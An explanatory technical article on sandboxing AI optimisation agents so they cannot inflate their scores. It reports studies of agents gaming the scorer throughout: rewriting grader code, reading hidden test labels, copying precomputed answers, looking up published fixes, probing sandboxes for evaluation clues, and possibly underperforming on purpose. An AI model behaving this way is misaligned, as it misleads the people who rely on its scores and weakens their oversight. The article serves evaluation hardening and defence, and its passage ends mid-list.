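# Sandboxing an AI optimiser that works against a scorer: file access, grader visibility and probes beyond granted permissions

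## An optimising agent, its scorer and the sandbox

An AI optimiser is an AI agent that repeatedly changes something, such as a program, a machine-learning model, a prompt or another agent, to raise a score. The scorer is everything that turns the optimiser's output into a number: the test data, the expected answers, any AI model that acts as a judge, and the grader code, which computes the score. Engineers usually run the optimiser inside a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. The scorer is often in the same sandbox, so the agent may be able to raise its score by reading or altering the scorer instead of doing the work better.

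A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and records them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results. Testing an agent means testing the model and its harness together. The harness and the sandbox determine which files the agent can open, whatever the model tries.

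### The loop

The agent works in rounds. In each round, it reads its task and the record of what it has already tried, picks a change, edits the files, runs an experiment and gets a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next round. Otherwise, it undoes the change. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about a hundred such rounds over roughly ten weeks to design an image-recognition network. People wrote the brief and stepped in at a few points to change the direction or repair a fault, but the agent picked the experiments and decided what to keep.

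Safdar and Saadeldin describe the keep-or-undo rule as greedy hill-climbing, in which the agent keeps any change that raises the score and undoes any that does not, even one that might have led to a higher score later. For sandboxing, it matters more that the rule compares only two numbers, so a change that raises the score for a bad reason is kept just like a good one.

An optimiser that can edit files spends nearly all its time failing to improve its score. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,197 trials on three model-training tasks, of which 45 improved on the best score so far. Another 592 ran properly without improving it, and the rest crashed, exceeded a size or time limit, or missed a required accuracy.

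### A classifier in a folder

For example, an agent might have to improve a classifier that sorts customer messages into complaints and everything else. The agent's folder holds the classifier's code, training messages with their correct labels, 1,000 test messages, and a file with the test labels. It also holds the code for the grader, a short program that compares the classifier's predictions with the test labels and prints the accuracy, which is the fraction of predictions that are correct. At the start, the classifier gets 820 test messages right, an accuracy of 0.82.

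The agent can build a better classifier, perhaps by cleaning up the training data or swapping in a stronger model. The classifier now gets 870 test messages right and should do about as well on future messages, which is what its owner wanted.

The agent can also change the grader code so that it prints 0.95 whatever the predictions are, without improving the classifier. This is tampering, which means changing the scorer or its output so that the reported score is false.

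The test labels can also reach the classifier, for instance if the agent adds the test messages to the training data. This is leakage, which means that protected test data or answers reach the agent or the thing it is improving. The grader code works correctly, and the classifier does get 990 of the 1,000 messages right, but it has memorised them and is no better than before on new messages.

| What the agent did | Correct on the 1,000 test messages | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on new messages |
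|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 820 | 0.82 | about 0.82 |
| Built a better classifier | 870 | 0.87 | about 0.87 |
| Tampered with the grader code | 820 | 0.95 | about 0.82 |
| Let the test labels leak | 990 | 0.99 | about 0.82 |

Tampering and leakage need different checks. To catch tampering, the owner can run a clean copy of the grader code on the same predictions, somewhere the agent cannot reach. This gives a trusted reference score, which is 0.82 where the agent's copy printed 0.95. The same check would miss leakage, because the clean copy would also give the leaked 0.99. To catch leakage, the owner needs a held-out set, meaning test items that the owner keeps from the optimiser and uses only to check the final result. In machine learning, "held out" usually means any data outside the training set. The 1,000 test messages do not qualify in the stricter sense used here, because the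 optimiser gets a score on them every round.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setup very close to this folder. The agents had one solution file to edit, a training set, a public test set with its answers included, and an evaluator that they could run but not change. They could not see a second, hidden test set. In one of the three tasks the labels were random, so no honest classifier could beat 50% except by luck. Language-model judges checked the runs for reward hacking. In the runs where they found it on this task, the public score exceeded the hidden score by a median of 25 percentage points. The median gap in the other runs was half a point. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the gap does not independently confirm their verdicts, but it does give an idea of how far a public score can differ from performance on unseen items.

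### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task that the score stands for. Its two main forms in a folder like this one are tampering and leakage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts the behaviour into six categories, which also include forging intermediate results to skip a step and disrupting the grader to avoid a bad mark.

The term implies nothing about motive. NIST, the US standards agency, holds that what matters for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to believe a score. A score of 0.99 obtained through a leak misleads the classifier's owner equally whether the agent meant to cheat or picked up the wrong file by mistake.

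Published definitions still differ on what an agent has to do before its behaviour counts as cheating. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, uses a broad definition that covers raising the score without solving the problem, getting the answer through a channel that the evaluation means to hide, and subverting the measurement itself. Under the second clause, an agent that finds the hidden answer already meets the definition. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) likewise define leakage by access. It occurs when the training code opens test data or anything that reveals it.

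Prasad and colleagues used a more lenient rule. On the coin-flip task, agents frequently read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, although their instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the evaluator. The judges were told not to count reading alone as reward hacking, provided the submitted solution did not contain the leak and its accuracy on the hidden test stayed near chance. The same act can therefore count as a violation in one benchmark and as harmless in another, so readers who compare their percentages need to know which rule each one used.

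### One grade or many rounds

Much of what researchers know about this behaviour comes from agents that get a single grade at the end. In Thaman's benchmark, the agent has 15 minutes, writes its results to an output folder, and stops. Grader code outside the sandbox then recomputes the right answers and marks the work. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, describes a stricter setup. The evaluator takes only the agent's changes to the source code, applies them in a fresh sandbox, and only then adds the hidden tests. Edited test files, installed packages and programs still running in the old workspace therefore don't affect the grade.

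Each attempt by a graded agent should also start in a clean environment. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history from earlier attempts.

An optimiser needs its edits and its record of past attempts to persist from one attempt to the next. This carry-over would spoil an independent test, but much of an optimiser's progress depends on it. In one 200-trial run by Ning and colleagues, agents that could see the shared history of ideas, scores and failures found 16 improvements, compared with 3 in a run of the same length without the history.

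A wrong score also does more harm when it persists across rounds. Suppose the classifier's test labels leak in round 12 and its measured accuracy jumps to 0.99. In round 13 the agent makes a real improvement that scores 0.87 without the leak, but undoes it because the loop compares it with 0.99. The wrong score affects every later round of an optimiser, whereas an agent graded only once would end up with one wrong number. Even if the agent never tampers with the scorer, each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and this information accumulates over many rounds.

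### Why the scorer sits so close

The test labels and the grader code may be left in the agent's folder because that is where they usually are when a person does the job. Atinafu and Cohen point out that in machine-learning work the grader is often a training or evaluation script in the agent's own workspace. Left to themselves, their agents tried to change it in about half of all episodes. Thaman notes that SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, also places test files within the agent's reach.

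Convenience is a large part of the reason for running the grader in the agent's sandbox, which already contains the trained model, data and software libraries the grader needs. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agents in sandboxes, introduced an option in May 2026 to grade in a separate sandbox. According to its announcement, the grader can then examine only files that have been copied across, so it cannot check a program that is still running, and each task must specify everything the grader will need.

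Debugging is another reason, because a bare score of 0.82 tells the agent very little. If it can run the tests and see which messages the classifier gets wrong, it can work on those, as a human programmer would. One of Ning and colleagues' tasks was to train an image classifier faster without falling below 96% accuracy. When a fast attempt just missed the threshold, the scorer returned its time and accuracy instead of a generic failure, so the next proposal could use that information.

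Copying files and starting a second sandbox also slightly lengthens each trial, and feedback helps only if it arrives in time to shape the next attempt. In the same study, a single agent completed about 2.3 trials an hour, while ten in parallel completed about 18.

These are fair reasons for letting an agent call the scorer often and get a useful answer back, but much weaker reasons for letting it edit the scorer. Ning and colleagues took all their scores from outside the code the agents could change, and the loop still ran through its 1,197 trials without anyone repairing it.

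### Listing, reading and writing

Saying that an agent "has access to" the scorer can refer to any of three permissions. Listing a directory shows the names of the files in it, reading a file shows its contents, and writing to a file changes them. Operating systems control these permissions separately. For example, *landlock(7)*, a Linux manual page, describes a feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files, with a separate right for each of the three and further rights for creating, renaming and removing files. A path restriction, which is a rule that sets what an agent may list, read or write and where, can therefore allow one of these and refuse another.

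In the classifier's folder, an agent that can only list files learns that a file of test labels exists. If it can read that file, leakage becomes possible. Reading the grader code shows how the program computes accuracy and which mistakes it would not detect, but it doesn't reveal the label of any particular message unless someone has written the answers into the code. Changing the grader code requires write permission. Making the whole scorer read-only, as in the set-up of Prasad and colleagues, therefore protects the grader code from edits but still lets the agent read the labels. The agent can run a grader that reads the labels without being able to read them itself, if the grader runs separately with its own permissions.

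An agent that can list files may find answers it can copy. In an episode that Thaman describes, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model listed its task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the task description had never mentioned, and copied the answers into its output. But any competent programmer also starts work on an unfamiliar project by listing its files. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged as reward hacking and found three false alarms. In all three, the agent had listed a directory but had not used what it found.

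Whoever sets up such a folder has to decide which files the agent should be able to open. Tighter limits make the score more trustworthy but give the agent less useful feedback. Some agents will try to open files they aren't allowed to. An agent that tries to open the label file may be looking for the answers or only checking what format the labels are in. The sandbox records the same refused access in both cases, so that record alone doesn't show why the agent tried to open the file.

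## Path restrictions: which files an agent can open

Suppose the agent working on the classifier tries to read the test labels. The model sends the harness a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and a file. If the tool is a file reader built into the harness, the harness requests the file from the operating system. If the tool runs commands, the harness starts a new program, which may start others, and any of these programs can also request files.

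The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file. It finds the file at the given path, checks whether the program has permission to open it, and returns either an open file or an error. The harness then passes the contents or the error message to the model as text.

The classifier's owner can put a rule at four points along this route: in the prompt, in the harness's tools, inside the process (running program) that runs the agent's code, or in the operating system and any container.

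### Four places for a rule

An instruction in the prompt not to open certain files is easy to add, but it affects only what the model tries to do. Anthropic makes this point in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, where it explains that the harness enforces the permission rules. The agents that Prasad and colleagues tested often read labels that their instructions told them not to read. The instruction is still worth including, because an agent that doesn't know the labels are off limits may open them by accident.

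The harness compares each tool call with a list of rules before running it. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a narrower rule blocks only the calls that match. The harness can check the text of the full request and the conversation that led to it. But when the agent runs a program it has written, the harness can check the command that starts the program, not the files the program opens. Anthropic's documentation warns that rules against reading a file cover the built-in file tools and the common file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens files itself. This is a large gap for an optimiser, because most of its work is writing and running scripts.

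Monitoring inside the process can fill part of the gap. Atinafu and Cohen modified the file operations in the process that runs each episode so that they logged every read and write, with the path, the script responsible, and a tag marking the data as training, validation, test or leaked. Under their stricter settings, a training script that tried to read test data got a permission error, and the log recorded the refusal.

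Such a log can explain a file access better than the operating system can. In *PEP 578*, Dower (2018) argued that system-level monitoring can report an action without the sequence of events that led to it. The proposal added audit hooks to Python, which are functions that Python calls whenever a program does something notable, such as opening a file.

However, the log covers only its own process. If the training script starts a separate program to unpack some data, the log doesn't record the files that program opens. The monitoring code also runs in the same process as the code it monitors, and that code may interfere with it. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) added a warning to the manual that malicious code can easily disable or bypass these hooks, and Dower wrote that all past attempts to build a sandbox inside Python had failed. Atinafu and Cohen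 don't claim to have built a complete sandbox, and they leave operating-system escapes out of their study. An in-process log with no reads of the label file is therefore fairly weak evidence that no program read it.

The kernel handles requests from every program, so a rule there also covers programs that the agent starts. Claude Code has an optional sandbox of this kind. According to Anthropic, its limits apply to shell commands and all the processes they start, but not to the built-in file tools, which follow the harness's permission rules. An owner who blocks the label file only in the sandbox or only in the permission rules therefore leaves it open through the other route. The University of Vermont gives the same warning in its guidance on Claude Code. Anthropic advises running the whole harness inside a container or a virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

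By default, Claude Code's sandbox is off, and if it is turned on but can't start, commands run without it. A command that fails inside the sandbox may also run again outside it, subject to approval. The owner can change all three settings and should do so before relying on the sandbox to protect a score.

The kernel identifies who is making a request only by the account that the program runs under. UT Austin's *OS isolation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a teacher who marks homework by running each student's program under the teacher's own account. The program can then open anything the teacher can, including private keys and the tests. Likewise, an agent that runs under its owner's account can open anything its owner can.

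A container avoids this by giving its processes a separate view of the file system, which contains only the directories that someone has mounted, or attached. It still shares the machine's kernel, whereas a virtual machine runs its own and is harder to escape. A container protects only the files that its owner leaves out of it. The slides compare two containers that use the same software. One receives the host's entire disk, so it restricts almost nothing. The other has a read-only copy of the homework, a fresh scratch area and no network access.

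### A file's name and the file itself

One file can have several paths. On Linux, two directory entries can lead to the same file, and one path can redirect to another. If a rule protects the labels only by comparing the requested path with a forbidden one, an agent can still open them through a different path.

A rule on the file itself applies whichever name the request uses. Landlock, the Linux feature with separate rights for listing, reading and writing, ties those rights to the inode, the kernel's record of a file as distinct from its names (Salaün, 2022, *Landlock LSM*).

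Claude Code's rules use names, but the harness checks both the path the agent requested and the file it resolves to. It refuses the request if either matches a deny rule, and it applies an allow rule only if both match. For the built-in tools, this closes much of the gap between the path a rule names and the file the agent actually opens.

Even a rule on the file itself doesn't cover copies. If the classifier's owner once saved the test labels in a backup folder, that backup has its own inode, so the rule on the original doesn't apply to it. The owner has to either find every copy or build the sandbox from an empty directory and add only what the agent needs.

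### Deciding what to allow

A denylist blocks the files it lists and leaves all others open, while an allowlist permits only the files it lists. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a classic paper on computer security, recommended the allowlist under the name "fail-safe defaults", which engineers now usually call deny by default.

They argued that people will overlook some files in any large system. If the classifier's owner leaves the training messages off an allowlist, the first training run fails and the owner fixes the list within minutes. But leaving the backup labels off a denylist causes no failure, and the only sign of the mistake may be a surprisingly good score.

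Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, which gives every program only the permissions it needs for its job. Here, that means giving the agent, the classifier and the grader separate permissions. The agent needs to read the training data and edit the classifier. The classifier needs the test messages when it makes predictions, but not their labels. The grader needs the predictions and the labels, but does not need to change the classifier.

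*ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build AI tools for biology, applies this division even within the scorer. The scorer runs in a separate environment from the agent. Inside it, the submitted tool runs under an account that can't open the private answers, and a different process computes the score. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the main benefit of least privilege as limiting the damage from accidents and errors. Here, for example, an agent that can't read the test labels can't add them to the training data by mistake.

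A third principle, complete mediation, requires a permission check on every access to every object. A harness that checks its own file reader but lets scripts read freely doesn't meet this requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by relying on an earlier check, because the permissions might have changed since. Landlock checks a program's rights when it opens a file, and the open file keeps those rights even if the program hands it to another process. If the owner discovers in round 12 that the agent can read the labels and blocks the file, a process still running from round 11 may already have it open. The owner should therefore set restrictions before the agent starts and, after tightening them, stop any old processes.

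The owner can either refuse access to a file or leave it out of the environment. A refused file still exists, and the agent may infer from its name or the error message that someone wanted to protect it. Leaving the file out avoids the risk of getting an access rule wrong, and the agent can't read the file even if another restriction fails. However, an attempt to open a missing file looks much like a spelling mistake, while a refusal leaves a clearer record.

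Leaving files out of the sandbox works well for answers, but not for material the agent has to use. The owner can put that material in a directory mounted read-only, so programs in the sandbox can read it but not change it. For the classifier, the training messages could go in a read-only directory, and the test labels would stay out of the sandbox.

### Reduced file access in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

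Thaman tested a layout of this kind. The agent gets a read-only task directory that holds only the inputs for the current step. It can write to an output directory, the only place the grader checks for submissions, and to a scratch directory, which the grader ignores. The sandbox has no other workspace directories, so it doesn't contain the cached answers and grader metadata that sat beside the inputs in the ordinary version.

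The agent can experiment in the scratch directory without mixing half-finished files into its submission. When tasks form a chain, the harness copies the earlier results that the next step needs into a read-only part of the task directory. An optimiser's record of past attempts could be read-only in the same way.

The baseline was the ordinary version, which followed what Thaman describes as common practice in public benchmarks. Thaman then tried four defences, first one at a time and then together, in an ablation (an experiment that separates the effects of several components).

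| Defence | What it changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary layout | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names or embedded codes differ in each task instance | 5.2% |
| Step verification | The grader checks that each step really took place | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The directory layout above | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | Stricter checks on submissions, and protected grader and task files | 3.8% |
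| All four | | 0.8% |

Reduced file access alone removed a little over a third of the exploits. Leakage accounted for only about a quarter of all exploits in the benchmark, so reduced file access probably also prevented some tampering by making the task directory read-only. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 points available, so the defences must overlap. Thaman didn't test the other three together without reduced file access, so it is unclear how much the final 0.8% depends on it.

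The study covered 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all now at least a year old. Each attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the models that exploited often account for most of the exploits in the pooled figures. The 13 rates average about 4.6%, lower than the 6.5% baseline in the ablation, and the two figures probably cover different mixtures of tasks.

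Thaman gives no run count or margin of error for each defence on its own, and the difference between 3.8% and 4.1% is too small to show that hardened boundaries work better than reduced file access. The result for the combined defences is more certain, with a fall of 5.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 6.6.

Tighter restrictions could also have made the tasks harder to do honestly. Success fell from 83.2% to 82.8% with all four defences in place, a difference well within chance. Thaman doesn't report success for reduced file access alone. The success figures also include runs that reached the right answer through an exploit, such as the o3 run that copied the precomputed answers, so the rate of honest success may have held steady or risen. The same agent solved that task properly once the metadata directory was removed.

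Restrictions also matter more when the task is harder to do honestly. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from zero to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. An owner who sees no exploits on an easy task would therefore be unwise to loosen the restrictions for a difficult one. Thaman expects defences like these to give diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

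### Answers in a project's history

Sometimes the answer is in a file that belongs in the agent's folder. Software projects usually include a version history, a record of every past change. Some coding benchmarks are built from bugs that programmers have since fixed, and if the history in the folder extends past the date of the fix, it contains the answer. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual both use such bugs from public projects, so the fix is often on the web too.

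*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. The auditor found that the agent had looked up the published fix online in 57% of the runs and had taken it from the project's history in 9%. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer instead of working it out.

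Cursor then built a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the project's history with a single entry, the current state of the code. The agent can still use version control for its own changes. The harness restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access except to an allowlist of sites for downloading software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
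|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

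The score of Composer, Cursor's own model, fell the most on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer scored higher than GPT-5.5 in the standard harness and lower in the strict one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from about 15 points in the standard harness to 6 in the strict one, so much of the larger lead came from finding answers better, not from programming better.

Cursor removed the history and closed the network at the same time, so these drops in score show only the combined effect. The audit suggests that the web was the larger source. Agents may also use the web legitimately, for instance to read documentation, so part of each drop could come from losing that help. This effect can't be large for every model, though, because Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on each benchmark.

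The gap also depended on the prompt. Jain reports that attempts to find the answer became more common when Cursor told the model to work without stopping, which is roughly the instruction an optimiser gets.

SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its environments. Jain doesn't recommend removing history and internet access everywhere, because some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses everything around a real project. The owner has to decide what the score should measure before deciding which files would make that score invalid.

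### What the agent can infer from the rest

An agent can still learn about its surroundings when the answers are hidden. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested how much an agent could learn from inside one of AISI's own sandboxes. Researchers blocked external network access, leaving only the internal connections the agent needed to reach language models. They then told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to discover how and why it had been deployed.

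OpenClaw identified the organisation, the full name of an employee, the cloud provider and much of the internal system that handled its requests. It found clues in places such as network settings, hardware identifiers and its own configuration files. One request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. Least privilege is meant to prevent this kind of exposure, since an agent that uses one model has little need for the names of a thousand others. AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

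AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can work out, not how often one would try during ordinary work. For the classifier's owner, it means an allowlist can keep the test labels out of reach while the agent can still tell from the permitted files that it is in a test. OpenClaw concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. An agent that concludes this may behave differently than it would in real use, and could even underperform on purpose. Removing more detail may not help because, as AISI points out, an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

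## Write access: protecting the scorer from being changed

A score has integrity if it equals the score that unmodified grader code would give the same work. The leaked 0.99 therefore has integrity, but the tampered 0.95 from the classifier's folder does not. Integrity depends on what the agent can write to, including the grader code, the expected answers and the file that stores the result.

### Locking the scoring, the test data or both

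Atinafu and Cohen tested one defence against tampering and one against leakage, separately and together. Each episode of their benchmark starts with a fresh copy of a task folder. The agent proposes edits to the files, and a separate program applies them, trains the model and runs the evaluation script. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from tables, recognising objects in small photographs, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion).

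The tasks ran under four sets of rules:

- With everything open, the agent could edit the evaluation script and the training code could read the test data.
- With scoring locked, the agent could still edit the script, but the score came from a clean copy outside the folder.
- With test data denied, the training code got an error if it tried to read the test files, but the agent's version of the script still produced the score.
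- The strictest rules combined both defences.

A scripted attacker, which always tried both tampering and leakage, ran 120 episodes under each set of rules with each model. "Natural" agents, whose prompt only asked them to improve the metric, ran 240. The table shows how often each kind of attempt succeeded. The success rates were the same for both models.

| Rules | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Tampering by natural agents |
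|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence alone left the other route fully open, and combining them closed both. The scripted attacker does much the same thing every time, so its perfect scores and zeros confirm that the defences work as built. They don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker that tries something new, such as poisoning the training data.

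The natural agents' rate of exactly 50% for both models is suspiciously round. It pools two agents that ran equally often, which the paper calls "naive" and "instruction". One may have edited the evaluation script every time and the other never, which would produce this rate. The paper doesn't report the two separately, so this is a guess. If it is right, the 50% mostly reflects which two agents the study included, and a third could have moved it to 33% or 67%.

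The natural agents made no logged attempt to use test data during training. This may be partly because agents in this set-up submit edits instead of exploring the folder freely. The log also misses files opened by separate programs. Both models are more than two years old and far weaker than current ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two routes need separate defences than of how often a modern agent would tamper.

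### Recognising a changed score

To detect tampering, the benchmark compares the evaluation script's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, with the original script's hash. It also compares the reported score with the trusted reference score. If the scores differ but there is no sign of tampering or leakage, the benchmark labels the episode inconclusive.

This caution was useful because a control agent that changed nothing still produced differing scores in 7 of 120 open episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Across all the rules, the detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes.

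However, an agent that makes no edits can't set off a check for edited files, so the control doesn't show how the detectors would respond to honest edits to the evaluation script, such as fixing a bug or printing more detail. Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the script as attempted tampering. An owner who uses the same definition should look at what changed before accusing the agent.

Locking the scoring added about 25–31% to the natural agents' median running time, while denying access to test data added only a few per cent. With the control agent, both defences together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the natural agents' extra evaluations, which require more trusted checks. An optimiser also evaluates its work repeatedly, so its overhead will probably be closer to 25–31%.

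### Clean copies and restored files

To compute a trusted reference score, the owner needs clean copies of the grader's code and everything that code depends on. The classifier's grader reads a file of labels and uses software libraries. If the agent can change either, a clean copy of the grader code can still give a false score.

Recomputing the score also does not undo the tampering. Suppose the agent improves the classifier from 0.82 to 0.87 and, in the same edit, alters the grader to always print 0.95. The recomputed score of 0.87 beats 0.82, so the loop keeps the whole edit, including the altered grader. If the agent uses that grader for quick checks between official scores, it will see 0.95 for everything it tries.

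Restoring the scorer's files after each edit prevents an optimiser from changing how it is scored. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that may rewrite any part of a coding agent's harness so that the agent's code both works and resists attack. The system takes a snapshot of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests before every editing step and forcibly restores them afterwards, so no edit to these files survives into the version being evaluated. Each evaluation then runs in an isolated container without network access.

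Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the container and the restore step. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run reported 100% on every measure. They don't say how many times they did this, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. The protections guard only against tampering, and one variant reached a perfect score with all of them on.

Some tests have to stay editable by the optimiser because they are part of the harness. These self-tests check that a new version of the harness still works before the system spends time on a full evaluation. The easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it, so the system checks that every named assertion in the old version's self-tests still exists in the new one.

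### Edits that later rounds inherit

In a loop, later versions inherit an altered scorer. If the classifier's grader prints 0.95 whatever the predictions, no later version can beat the best score so far, so the loop undoes every real improvement, as it did after the leak in round 12. If the altered grader instead adds a fixed bonus to each score, the loop can still rank versions correctly, but every score it records is false.

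In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for inherited edits of this kind in published records. A self-improving agent is an optimiser that works on its own harness, which may include the code that evaluates each version and decides which to keep. Tampering can be hard to spot. In one example, two lines in a much larger, otherwise harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

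The audit gives each suspect edit two labels. One is the part of the loop where the problem occurs: running a version, evaluating it, selecting which version to keep, recording results, or passing material on to later rounds. The other is the obligation that the edit breaks, and there are seven of these:

- A measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it.
- Records must match what happened.
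- The loop must follow its own procedures.
- Actions must stay within the agent's permissions.
- Protected files must stay intact.
- Results must carry the right source.
- Nothing required may be missing.

The edit that saves an accuracy of 1.0 is a recording problem that breaks the rule about matching records.

Real edits don't come with verified labels, so the researchers first tested their auditors on planted ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote pairs of edits and inserted them into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair sat in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one was tampering. As an auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts. Sol found 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, at about thirty times the cost.

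The researchers then used Luna to audit the released records of four self-improving systems. The audit also included ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents change their task workspaces but not their own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
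| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, which ran for 80 to 100 rounds, the final agent still contained some findings from the first ten rounds. Runs of 20 rounds or fewer accumulated little. The records for ADAS don't show which version descended from which, so the researchers couldn't trace its findings.

The definition of tampering covers lost records and missing sources, and ignores intent and whether the edit helped the agent, so these percentages don't measure how often a system inflated its score. The auditor also makes mistakes, which add up when one round contains many edits. At a false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones,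 which closely resembled tampering. Luna also misses about a quarter of real cases. The differences between systems and the persistence of early findings are more informative than any single rate.

In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, but in DGM a notably large share, 30%, concerned the recording of results. Protecting only the grader code would leave the recorded results open to change, and an optimiser's later choices depend on them.

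### When the grader works in the agent's sandbox

Sometimes the grader has to work in the agent's environment because it needs to run the finished program with all its software installed. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 60 software-engineering tasks, and an AI model grades each task against a hidden rubric, a list of criteria for that task. The grader reads the record of the agent's session, inspects the code and runs it, all in the container the agent has just used. The benchmark therefore needs a separate safeguard for each way the agent could affect the grade through what it left behind.

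| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent reads or changes the rubric | The rubric enters the container only after the agent's turn ends |
| A program that the agent left running interferes | The benchmark stops such programs before grading and again at later stages |
| The agent changes the tests so that they pass | Test output counts only as evidence, and the grader sees the agent's edits beside it |
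| The agent leaves instructions for the AI grader | The grader ignores instruction files in the workspace |
| The agent writes its own grade | The grade comes directly from the grader's output, not from a file the agent could change |
| The agent replaces the grading program | The benchmark compares the program's hash with the official release |

The benchmark also records a tamper flag when it detects something suspicious, such as altered system software or a results file that exists before grading starts.

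Treating test output as evidence is the most unusual of these choices. A conventional grader accepts "all tests passed" as the result, so an agent can pass by changing what the tests print. An AI grader that also sees the edits may notice that the agent rewrote a test, but the score then depends on the grader's judgment. Three candidate AI graders agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. This comparison didn't include the model that now does the grading, and it didn't measure how well graders spot altered tests. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often the tamper flags were raised.

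Adding the rubric to the container late protects it because the agent has already finished. But an optimiser runs in rounds, so a rubric left there after one round would be within its reach in the next. The optimiser's owner could instead grade each version in a disposable copy of the sandbox and return only the score and whatever feedback the agent should see.

### An agent with full rights

The problem is harder when the agent controls the whole sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 training environments. The agents run commands in the sandbox as root, the Linux account with the broadest rights, so they can rewrite almost any file, including the compilers and system libraries that their finished program depends on. A check inside the sandbox may therefore rely on something the agents have changed.

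For this reason, a server outside the sandbox checks whether the files are intact. Before the agents start, it records a baseline of the development tools and the inputs to grading. It later compares a new listing with that baseline, using a timestamp that even the agents' account can't reset. It repeats the comparison after grading, before giving credit, so a change made during grading can still count against the agents.

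Zarov and colleagues considered several simpler designs and rejected them:

- Isolating the submitted program while it runs limits what it can do, but a program may already contain a table of copied answers.
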